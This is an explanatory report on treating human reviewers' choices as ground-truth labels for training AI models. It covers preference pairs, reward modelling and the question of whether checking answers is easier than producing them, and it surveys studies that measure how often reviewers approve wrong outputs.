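# Human Choices as Ground-Truth Labels: When Reviewers Can Identify the Best AI Output

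## What does it mean to treat a reviewer's choice as the correct answer?

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements. People compare a system's outputs, approve them, correct them or supply their own answers, and the developer adjusts the system so that its outputs agree with their decisions. Most tasks have no list of correct answers, so the developer uses these decisions instead, assuming that whatever a person chose is correct, or at least closer to correct than the alternatives.

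*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that builds a machine-learning model to predict diagnoses from patient visits. Some of the doctors' diagnoses it has on file are wrong, but finding each patient's true condition would cost too much or take too long, so the company typically trains the model on all of them, correct or not. It then tests the model against the same doctors' diagnoses, so repeating a doctor's mistake counts as a correct answer.

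Suppose the doctors are right in 85 visits out of 100. A model that copies them perfectly will score 100% on the company's test, even though it gives the wrong diagnosis in 15 of those visits. A model that found the true condition every time would score 85% and look worse. The company couldn't discover either fact from its own files.

### Ground truth and label

The ground truth is the correct answer to a task, regardless of what anyone believes. In the example, it is the disease the patient actually has. A label is a recorded judgement that a developer uses to train or score a model. In the example, it is the doctor's entry in the file. Once the company puts its model into use, doctors see the model's suggestion before they decide. They then become reviewers, meaning people whose judgement of an AI output becomes a label. Paid raters and ordinary users can be reviewers too.

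Machine-learning researchers do not always distinguish between the first two terms. "Ground truth" came into use in remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a measurement taken on the ground rather than an interpretation of data gathered from far away. In machine learning, it now commonly means the data set that developers treat as true. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes an even looser usage, in which ground truth is whatever the labellers label.

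Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people always construct ground truth through choices they could have made differently. In one of their examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which scheme is right depends on what people want to use the map for.

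This is a fair point about questions, but it applies less to answers. No fact about Mars settles whether a map should have 5 classes or 14. Once someone has fixed the classes, though, the terrain at a given spot belongs to one of them regardless of who labels it, borderline cases aside. Högberg and colleagues rely on the same distinction in another example. The makers of a catalogue of Martian craters counted a crater as "fresh" only if they had images from before and after the impact. Högberg and colleagues note that some fresh craters are therefore probably labelled "not fresh", which makes sense only if a crater's freshness is distinct from its label.

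### Three kinds of label

Some labels are the reviewer's own answer, such as the diagnosis a doctor writes down after examining a patient. A model can imitate this kind of label directly because it is a complete answer.

Other labels are choices among outputs, where the reviewer sees two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best. With two answers, the result is a preference pair, which contains both outputs and a record of which one the reviewer chose. Cox (2026) reported in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, for the technology news site 404 Media, that contractors for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot compare two edited versions of a picture side by side and pick the better one. A preference pair shows that one output beat another, but not whether the winner was any good.

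A reviewer may also see a single output and accept or correct it. The Copilot contractors do some of this when they judge whether a generated image fulfilled the user's request. Acceptance means that the output met whatever standard the reviewer had in mind, and accepting a wrong output is a false approval. A correction again gives the developer a complete answer, but one that began as the model's and may keep much of it. A doctor who signs or changes a model's suggested diagnosis produces labels of this kind.

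### The selection assumption

Sühr and colleagues formalize the developer's position. A problem X (the symptoms) has an optimal solution Y*, the ground truth. The model suggests a solution Y_M. The human expert sees both the problem and the suggestion, and submits Y_H. The developer wants a model whose answers are as close as possible to Y*. It cannot compute that distance because it does not have Y*, so it trains the next model to give answers as close as possible to Y_H.

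Whether the next model improves then depends on whether Y_H is better than Y_M. Sühr and colleagues write that the labels would get better over time if people could "easily compare available solutions and pick the one that is closest to" the ground truth. They offer this condition, called the selection assumption in this report, as an example and do not claim that it holds.

It is easy to see why the assumption would be enough. Score each answer from 0 to 1 by its closeness to the ground truth. If the doctor's own idea is worth 0.8 and the model's suggestion 0.7, the doctor submits the 0.8. If the suggestion is worth 0.9, the doctor takes the suggestion. In symbols, with U for the score:

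U(label) = max(U(own answer), U(model's answer)) ≥ U(model's answer)

The label is never worse than the old model's answer, so a new model that learned these labels perfectly would never be worse than the old one. The new model might still be poor, though. If the two candidates are worth 0.2 and 0.3, the label is the one worth 0.3.

Deciding which answer is "closest" also requires a measure of distance. Sühr and colleagues define one in general terms, counting an answer as better if it is nearer to the ground truth by more than some small threshold. Applying this definition to a real task takes judgement. If two diagnoses are both wrong, one doctor may consider the one that names the right organ closer, while another may favour the one that leads to the right drug.

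The selection assumption concerns the moment of choice. For the choice to do its work in training, five separate conditions have to hold.

1. A good answer is among the options. A reviewer who compares two wrong diagnoses can pick only the less wrong one, and the resulting preference pair looks exactly like a pair with a correct answer in it.
2. The reviewer can tell which answer it is. A correct diagnosis may take the knowledge of several specialists, as Sühr and colleagues point out, and even where one expert is enough, that expert can misread the symptoms.
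3. The reviewer chooses it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for various AI companies who either chose at random or picked the worst output on purpose, as sabotage. Good faith is no guarantee either: in an experiment by Sühr and colleagues with a packing puzzle, people sometimes submitted solutions worse than the model's suggestion although the screen showed the value of both.
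4. The record preserves the choice. Högberg and colleagues tell the story of a much-used data set that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous on the authority of an Audubon Society field guide. Its compiler put the mushrooms of "unknown edibility" in with the poisonous ones. That was prudent, but the data set does not show which ones they were, and models have trained on the two-way division ever since.
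5. The model learns the reason for the choice. A label shows what the reviewer picked and seldom why. Högberg and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical AI by Lebovitz and colleagues, who found that the ground truth contained the "know-what" of clinical practice without the "know-how". A model can match such labels by some route that no clinician would take.

Small failures add up across these conditions. If each of the first four held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, about 81% of labels would meet all four (0.95⁴). Hiring better reviewers mainly helps with telling the good answer from the bad and choosing it. It doesn't help when both answers are wrong or when the form has no "unknown" option.

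### Fact and preference

The argument so far assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the reviewer. That is true for a diagnosis or a mathematical proof. A gap in a proof makes it invalid even if every reader misses the gap. But for the tone of a letter or the look of a picture, the audience's preference is the standard, so an answer that the whole audience dislikes cannot be correct.

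*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats recognising objects and reading handwritten digits as factual tasks, where it is reasonable to assume one shared truth. When labellers judge whether a comment is toxic or what sentiment a text expresses, they may disagree because the text has several coherent readings, without anyone being mistaken. Whether a given data set has one shared truth is partly an empirical question. Labellers may disagree because some items are hard, some labellers are consistently stricter than others, or some groups consistently read the material differently.

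Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, approaches the same divide by asking why a developer should listen to reviewers at all. Coyne separates three answers:

- Extension: reviewers apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers may overrule them whenever they disagree.
- Evidence: reviewers supply independent evidence about something, either a plain fact or what a community believes and prefers. For plain facts, they need knowledge of the subject.
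- Authority: reviewers decide how the system should behave, on behalf of the wider population, somewhat as a small legislature would. What matters then is that they represent that population.

The selection assumption treats a reviewer's choice as evidence about a fact, so the choice can be wrong. A reviewer with authority, in Coyne's sense, can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. This difference affects how to interpret agreement between reviewers. Agreement is a sensible sign of quality when reviewers are all trying to detect the same fact, but when they represent a population with divided tastes, high agreement may only mean that the developer recruited people who are too similar.

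Developers do not always keep these roles apart. The Copilot instructions that Cox obtained tell contractors, "Your gut reaction as a human viewer matters", which makes the viewer's taste the standard. They also say that "Human intuition is good at catching subtle quality differences" that are hard to put into words. This treats the contractor as a detector of quality and implies that the reason for the choice will not be recorded.

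Even when a task is purely a matter of taste, a reviewer's choice can be wrong. A contractor who prefers the left-hand picture is the final authority on their own taste, but the picture was meant for somebody else. Högberg and colleagues cite researchers who used 40 contractors to align a GPT-3 model, one of OpenAI's earlier language models, in 2022 and warned that those contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the model would affect. Many preference tasks therefore still depend on a fact, which is what the intended audience would prefer, and a handful of paid reviewers may be poor evidence of it.

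Most requests to a chatbot involve both matters of fact and matters of preference. A reply to a worried patient about a drug gives a dose, which can be right or wrong, in a manner that may or may not suit the patient. If the reviewer makes one overall choice between two replies, no one can tell from the record whether the dose or the manner decided it. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and treating each according to its kind. That seems right, though it takes more of each reviewer's time, and a developer who wants a single score still has to decide how to weigh warmth against accuracy.

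### From labels to a trained model

The simplest way to use a label is imitation. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the accepted answer to a prompt more likely. The healthcare company does this when it selects the model whose predictions differ least from its doctors' latest diagnoses. Imitation needs complete answers, which reviewers supply by writing their own, correcting the model's outputs or accepting them.

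Preference pairs call for something else, since the winner of a pair may be merely the better of two weak answers. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne describes it in four steps:

1. Reviewers rank different outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several reviewers judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority rule.
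3. From these rankings the developer trains a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any possible output.
4. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Developers use the reward model because training needs far more judgements than people could make by hand. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. The second step can also lose information, because majority rule gives a three-to-two vote the same label as a five-to-nil vote, while a percentage would keep the difference.

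To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and P is the probability that a reviewer picks A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and P is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that about 73 in 100 reviewers would choose A. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split.

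In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the choices and adjusting the scores until the predictions fit them. If 73 of 100 reviewers chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result as 2 and 1, and a high score does not measure correctness. The calculation does not use the ground truth. If A is the wrong diagnosis and 73 reviewers chose it, A still ends up about 1 point ahead.

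The formula also places every output on a single scale, which suits some tasks better than others. If half of an audience strongly prefers a formal letter and the other half strongly prefers a casual one, the best-fitting gap between the two letters is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared either way.

### Project Lily

Leaked documents show how OpenAI collected judgements of this sort in 2026. According to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, the company had hundreds of contractors reading real conversations between users and ChatGPT in order to improve the chatbot's replies. (Cox later found that employers had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work.)

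A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, but not the username. Sometimes a "user memories summary" above the prompt describes what the person has used the chatbot for and, in some cases, the part of the world where they may live. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledges that the filter can miss things.

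The contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated. The contractor has to infer the user's intent from the prompt, and Cox's account gives no sign that the user is available to ask. If the inference is wrong, the contractor will rate the replies against the wrong task, however carefully. The written critique gives the developer some of the reasons that a bare choice between two outputs would leave out.

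According to one of the instruction guides, an excellent reply should show an understanding of the user's intent, give "helpful and accurate assistance", and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. The task is mixed in the sense above, since the guide lists accuracy and warmth in the same sentence.

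It is less clear how much accuracy counts. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a second-hand account of 404 Media's reporting, says that the project does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check the facts. It also relays one reviewer's complaint that the instructions keep changing and often contradict each other. If that account is right, a contractor who followed the instructions exactly could give a high rating to a reply with excellent style and a subtle factual error. The rating would be a sound judgement of style, but a developer would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the reply was true.

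## Is it easier to recognise the best answer than to produce it?

Reviewers who choose between answers don't have to be able to write one, which explains much of the appeal of training on choices. If recognising a good answer takes less skill than producing it, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. Otherwise, their choices become unreliable when the system becomes more skilled than they are.

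Researchers often summarise the hopeful view as "verification is easier than generation", where generation means producing an answer. "Verification" can mean either comparing two answers to see which is better or establishing that a single answer is correct. Comparing can be easy even when establishing correctness is nearly impossible, and the selection assumption requires only that reviewers can compare answers.

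### Tasks that are easy to check

A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates against the rules. Checking a finished grid takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the digits printed at the start are still in place. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei, 2025) gives this and other examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. Another is building a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years, although any visitor can quickly see whether the site works.

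*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave early evidence that people can help train behaviour they recognise but cannot necessarily demonstrate. Few people could control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to show it a backflip, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good one. Instead, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot trained to score well on it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

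Christiano and colleagues also tried the method on tasks where a programmed score served as the ground truth. They hid this score from the learning system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 human choices performed nearly as well as one trained on the score itself. Results varied more on seven Atari games. In Q*bert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

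These results show only that people can teach behaviour they can see. The standard robotics tasks deduct points for using too much force at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see force.

A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed in their research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They name yes-or-no questions as an exception, because a reviewer has to work out the answer to a hard question to check whether "yes" is right. They argue that evaluation becomes the easier task again if the reviewer also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to devise. A diagnosis given without an explanation is close to their exception, because the name of a disease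 alone doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

Leike (2022) argues more broadly, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Part of the support comes from theoretical computer science, where the class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Leike also gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can judge work in far less time than it took to do.

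Leike's most specific evidence concerns academic papers. Writing one for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could occur by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). The committees could also agree and both be wrong, because they may like the same kind of flawed paper. Leike grants that the figures concern what it takes to get a paper into NeurIPS, not whether those papers advance knowledge.

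### Tasks that are hard to check

The argument from NP does not show that solutions in general are quick to check, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The everyday cases may have a similar selection bias, since people watch sports they can follow and companies outsource work they can inspect.

Computer science also supplies a counterexample. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Checking is harder here because the procedure has to work on any program, whereas the writer can choose an easy one.

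A defender of the slogan can answer that a checker may refuse difficult cases. If it is unclear whether a program will stop, the checker can ask for a clearer one. This works when the checker can see that a program is unclear, but not when the program looks harmless and contains a hidden flaw, whether accidental or deliberate.

In computer security, judging code can be harder than writing it. A careful programmer can keep to techniques that are known to be safe, while someone reviewing unfamiliar code has to rule out every possible hole. A visitor can tell that a website works without being able to tell whether it leaks passwords. But once someone points out a particular hole, reviewers can often confirm it quickly, which is one reason to give them AI assistance.

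A reviewer comparing a preference pair can't send the work back and must choose one of the two answers, even when both are too obscure to judge. The defender's answer therefore applies better to reviewers who can reject an output than to those who must choose one.

Wei and Leike both accept exceptions. Wei notes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing whether it is good for people would take years. Leike points to food supplements, which buyers cannot test without laboratory equipment, and notes that the market is often full of poor products. Leike also suggests that if a reviewer is not allowed to run a piece of code, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

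Some outputs are easy to check only because somebody did the hard work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. Preparing such materials is useful for building an automatic check, but it does little to support using human choices as labels, because a developer who has the answer key already has the ground truth and doesn't need a reviewer to choose.

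The dispute matters well beyond data labelling. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of a wide disagreement with Paul Christiano, lead author of the backflip experiment, to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. Someone who thinks they are should also expect delegation to generally work, because people can hand over a task and judge the result.

### A packing problem

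The word "verification" covers two different jobs, as a small example shows. Suppose a case can hold 15 kg and its owner wants to pack the most valuable combination of these six items.

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 8 kg | £41 |
| Radio | 7 kg | £34 |
| Clock | 6 kg | £32 |
| Vase | 5 kg | £25 |
| Book | 4 kg | £19 |
| Pan | 3 kg | £13 |

A model suggests two sets of items to pack. The lamp and the radio weigh 15 kg and are worth £75. The lamp and the clock weigh 14 kg and are worth £73. The reviewer correctly picks the lamp and the radio by adding up the figures, which takes no skill at packing.

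The clock, the vase and the book make a better load, because they also weigh 15 kg but are worth £76. Anyone who finds that load can prove at once that £75 is not the maximum, but proving that £76 is the maximum means ruling out every other load. Six items can be combined in 64 ways, 29 of which fit in the case, so a reviewer could list them all. Each extra item doubles the number of combinations, and 30 items give more than a billion. Some methods can skip most of them, but computer scientists know of none that is fast on every large problem.

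Sometimes a reviewer can use an upper bound in place of most of the search. Suppose the owner could cut items into pieces and filled the case in order of value per kilogram, highest first. The case would then hold the clock, the lamp and a fifth of the vase, which together weigh 15 kg and are worth £78. No packing of whole items can be worth more than that, so the reviewer can be sure that the £76 load is within £2 of the best, even without knowing whether it is the best.

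Both sides are therefore right about this puzzle, because they have different tasks in mind. The reviewer can easily pick the better of two loads, so the selection assumption holds. But a developer who recorded the chosen load as the correct answer would record £75 when the ground truth is £76.

A system can still make a lot of progress just by comparing answers. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, improves solutions by generating candidates and keeping those that score well. In an example from Wei, the task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Measuring two arrangements shows which is smaller, so the system can keep improving its solution even though nobody knows the best one.

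Packing problems are unusually easy to review because each item's weight and value are given, so a reviewer can compare two answers by adding up the numbers. A doctor comparing two diagnoses has no such numbers. Judging which diagnosis is closer to the truth takes much of the knowledge needed to make one, so reviewing may be only slightly easier than diagnosing.

### Models that check their own proofs

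*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities directly in language models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time, produced 200 step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Human experts then judged each of the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient support or rested on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% of the steps as correct.

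Each of the three models then judged its own steps without seeing the experts' verdicts. On most problems, all three judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

However, this comparison overstates the checker's skill, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck, which is rarely true of a step in a proof. If a model writes 6 correct steps out of 10 and then approves every step without reading any of them, it also judges 6 out of 10 correctly. If it wrote only 2 correct steps, it could still judge about 5 correctly by tossing a coin for each verdict.

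A fairer measure averages a checker's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so that approving every step and guessing at random both score 50%. Across all 200 solutions, GPT-5 scored 87% on this measure, which shows that it can tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, scored 54%. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker checkers approved nearly every step, so their labels would contain many false approvals.

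This evidence does not settle whether people find it easier to recognise the best answer than to produce it. Pandit and colleagues did not compare how well people check proofs with how well they write them. They used experts' judgements as the ground truth. The experts had the official solutions, and their work went through three rounds of review. The whole process took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution, and most developers could not spend that much time on each label.

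The checker in the self-checking test was also exactly as capable as the writer, whereas a human reviewer may be much less capable than the model under review. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such mismatches by having 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. The 4,444 problems came from mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers. Checkers were more likely to reject correct solutions when the problems were hard, and they were worse at catching errors made by strong models than by weak ones.

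These findings are about models, and people may differ. If people behave similarly, a reviewer who catches most of one model's mistakes may miss many of its successor's, even though the successor makes fewer. Measuring human reviewers' error rates is the only way to tell how serious this is.

### What a choice between two answers guarantees

Even a reliable reviewer can do only so much, and simple arithmetic gives the limits. Let p be the probability that any one answer is right. Let a be the probability that the reviewer picks the right answer from a mixed pair, meaning a pair with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose also that one answer's being right makes the other no more or less likely to be right. There are three cases:

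- Both answers are right, with probability p². The chosen answer is then right whichever one the reviewer picks.
- One is right and one is wrong, with probability 2p(1−p). The chosen answer is then right with probability a.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1−p)². The chosen answer is then certainly wrong.

Adding up the ways to end with a right answer gives:

P(chosen answer is right) = p² + 2p(1−p)a = p + p(1−p)(2a−1)

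The p at the start of the last expression is what a coin toss would achieve, and the rest is what the reviewer adds. The table shows the result for models and reviewers of different quality.

| Chance that each answer is right (p) | Misled reviewer (a = 0.4) | Coin toss (a = 0.5) | Fair reviewer (a = 0.75) | Perfect reviewer (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.0975 |
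| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.882 | 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.99 |

A fair reviewer raises the share of right answers from 50% to 62.5% when the model is right half the time. When the model is right 5% of the time, the same reviewer raises it only to about 7.4%. Even a perfect reviewer would leave more than 90% of the chosen answers wrong in this second case, because there are too few right answers to choose from.

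The column for the misled reviewer describes someone who finds wrong answers slightly more convincing than right ones, perhaps because the wrong answers are more fluent. The developer would get better labels by choosing at random than by using this reviewer's choices.

The formula may also overestimate the share of mixed pairs, because two answers from the same model often share a mistake. If m is the actual share of mixed pairs, the chosen answer is right with probability p + m(2a−1)/2. With p = 0.5 and independent answers, half of all pairs are mixed, and the fair reviewer chooses a right answer 62.5% of the time. If only a fifth are mixed, that falls to 55%. If the two answers are always both right or both wrong, choosing between them does not improve accuracy.

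### Screening many candidates

Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right. With 20 independent answers, each with a 5% chance of being right, that likelihood is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A perfect reviewer would find a right answer whenever there was one, but an imperfect reviewer could be fooled by the many additional wrong answers.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate answers, of which 20 are right and 980 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones will accept 18 right answers and 98 wrong ones. Only about 16% of the accepted answers are right.

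In general, if q is the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts and f the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, then:

P(right, given acceptance) = qt / (qt + (1−q)f)

This result depends heavily on q. If half the candidates were right, 90% of the answers the same reviewer accepted would be right. A developer who tests reviewers on an even mix of right and wrong answers could expect 90% and get 16% on a task where right answers are rare.

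In this example, accepting every right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right only from about 16% to 17%. Rejecting a larger share of the wrong answers would help much more. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the reviewer would have to accept fewer than 2% of the wrong ones. The same arithmetic applies when an AI system filters the candidates before a person sees them. Proof checkers, which are programs that test every step of a formal proof, are so useful for mathematics because they accept almost no wrong proofs.

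A better model raises q but may also raise f. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Suppose a new model is right 10% of the time instead of 2%, but its mistakes are so plausible that the reviewer now accepts 40% of them. The share of accepted answers that are right rises only from 16% to 20%.

### When every option is wrong

If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, about 90% of pairs contain two wrong answers (0.95²). A reviewer who isn't allowed to decline must still pick a winner, and the choice depends on what they are able to notice. They may pick the answer that is less wrong, as when a reviewer prefers the £75 load to the £73 one. They may also pick the longer or more polite answer, or just press the nearer button. The resulting preference pairs don't show which of these happened.

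A choice between wrong answers can still be useful. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, using language models as judges on tasks where the degree of error could be measured. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a proposed route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. When two of the models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, simply picked the less wrong answer in a pair, they were right 49.6% and 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

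Yao and colleagues got more accurate judgements by having models score each answer and keeping only the pairs with large score gaps, with a best accuracy of 70.9%. After they trained a model on pairs of wrong answers selected this way, its remaining mistakes were less serious, and it sometimes answered correctly where it had failed before. Developers can therefore still use some pairs in which both answers are wrong. The benefit depends on the judge being able to tell which answer is less wrong, and the raw choices showed almost no sign of that ability.

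A forced choice also doesn't record whether the winning output was acceptable. The reward model's scores don't show this either, because only the differences between them are meaningful, and Christiano and colleagues simply set their average to zero.

Extra answer options can preserve some of this information. Reviewers in the backflip experiment could mark two clips as equally good or say they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues stored "equally good" as an even split between the two clips and dropped the pairs reviewers could not compare. An even split still doesn't show whether the clips were both excellent or both terrible.

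Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, offers four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million of its votes from 2023 and 2024. Visitors chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of them. With only the first two buttons, each of those votes would have produced a winner. Later processing can still lose the distinction between a tie and "both are bad". When Chen and colleagues computed model ratings, they counted either vote as half a win for each model.

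A draw may reflect an easy question more than two evenly matched models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Chatbot Arena votes in which 30 to 40% were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because both models gave the same correct answer. How closely matched the models were made little difference to the likelihood of a draw.

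*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with ties concentrated among closely matched models. Its median tie rate is only 11.4%, so the two analyses may not count the same votes as ties. Either way, a developer can't safely treat a tie as proof that two models are equally good in general, because the question may just have been easy.

The "both are bad" label has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the reviewer's standards. Chen and colleagues describe a voter with a threshold r who presses the button when neither answer's perceived quality reaches it:

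both bad if max(quality of A, quality of B) < r

Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. However, voters who did pick a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. Because people had become harder to satisfy, an answer that reviewers accepted in 2023 might be rejected a year later.

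Chen and colleagues suggest always asking for both a forced choice between the answers and a separate verdict on whether they are acceptable. With the four buttons, a visitor who presses "both are bad" cannot also show which answer was less bad. Asking for both judgements takes a little more of the reviewer's time, but it would let a developer learn from the better of two poor answers without mistaking it for a good one.

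Even this fuller record contains only the faults the reviewer noticed. If two wrong diagnoses look sound to a doctor, the doctor will choose one and mark it acceptable.

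## How often do reviewers choose a wrong answer, and why?

Reviewers can't count the errors they missed, so measuring their error rate requires a second, more reliable verdict. Researchers usually get one by having someone re-examine work that reviewers have already approved, or by giving reviewers a known-answer set, meaning items whose ground truth was established independently.

### Re-examining approved work

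AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 recorded runs of AI agents attempting tasks on websites. Expert annotators marked each run as a success or a failure, and they agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had another expert re-examine 30 sampled runs that the annotators had marked successful. This expert studied the agents' actions, written reasoning and screenshots, and judged 8 of the 30 runs to be failures. In one, the agent had to find which item on a page had a desktop screenshot as its picture, but it picked one with a mobile screenshot. The description of this check doesn't include how long the expert spent on each run.

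By the stricter standard, about 27% of the sampled approvals were false. With only 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 44%. The expert also followed Rosset and colleagues' guidelines on what counts as success, so some of the 8 false approvals may reflect a different rule rather than an oversight.

Rosset and colleagues call the 27% a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of failed runs that annotators approved. That share can't be calculated from this sample because it depends on how many failed runs the annotators rejected. If they had rejected 32, they would have approved 8 of 40 failed runs, or 20%. If they had rejected 152, they would have approved 8 of 160, or 5%. A developer who trains on approved runs cares mostly about the 27%, because it is the share of those runs that failed.

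### Testing reviewers on known answers

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in a test on code. Eighty-six Python programmers took part, two-thirds of them professional developers. For each item, they saw a short working function, a description of what it does, and an assertion written by a language model, and had to say whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each programmer judged ten items in a session of 45 to 60 minutes and spent about two minutes on each.

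The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they approved about half of the wrong answers. They were equally confident either way, at about 4 out of 5. If half of all assertions were correct, only 59% of those they accepted would be correct (0.739 / (0.739 + 0.51)), a small gain over the 50% they would get by accepting everything.

Specialists did no better on a harder task. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written reports on their own fields. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly, even though they knew they had to pass hidden tests to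 receive full pay.

Huang and colleagues had planted an error in four out of five of those test items, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. The researchers who reviewed them misjudged about 39 of every 100 items, which means they approved between about 24% and 49% of the faulty ones. The lower figure assumes that they wrongly rejected all 20 sound items in every 100 and approved 19 of the 80 faulty ones. The higher figure assumes that they rejected no sound items and approved 39 faulty ones.

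Crowdworkers did somewhat better at checking ordinary sentences. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. The raters could search the web and spent about 2.4 minutes on each rating. They matched the verdicts of more carefully selected raters 75.1% of the time. This figure slightly understates their skill, because "can't confidently assess" counted as a wrong answer. It also doesn't show how many of the mistakes were approvals of inaccurate sentences.

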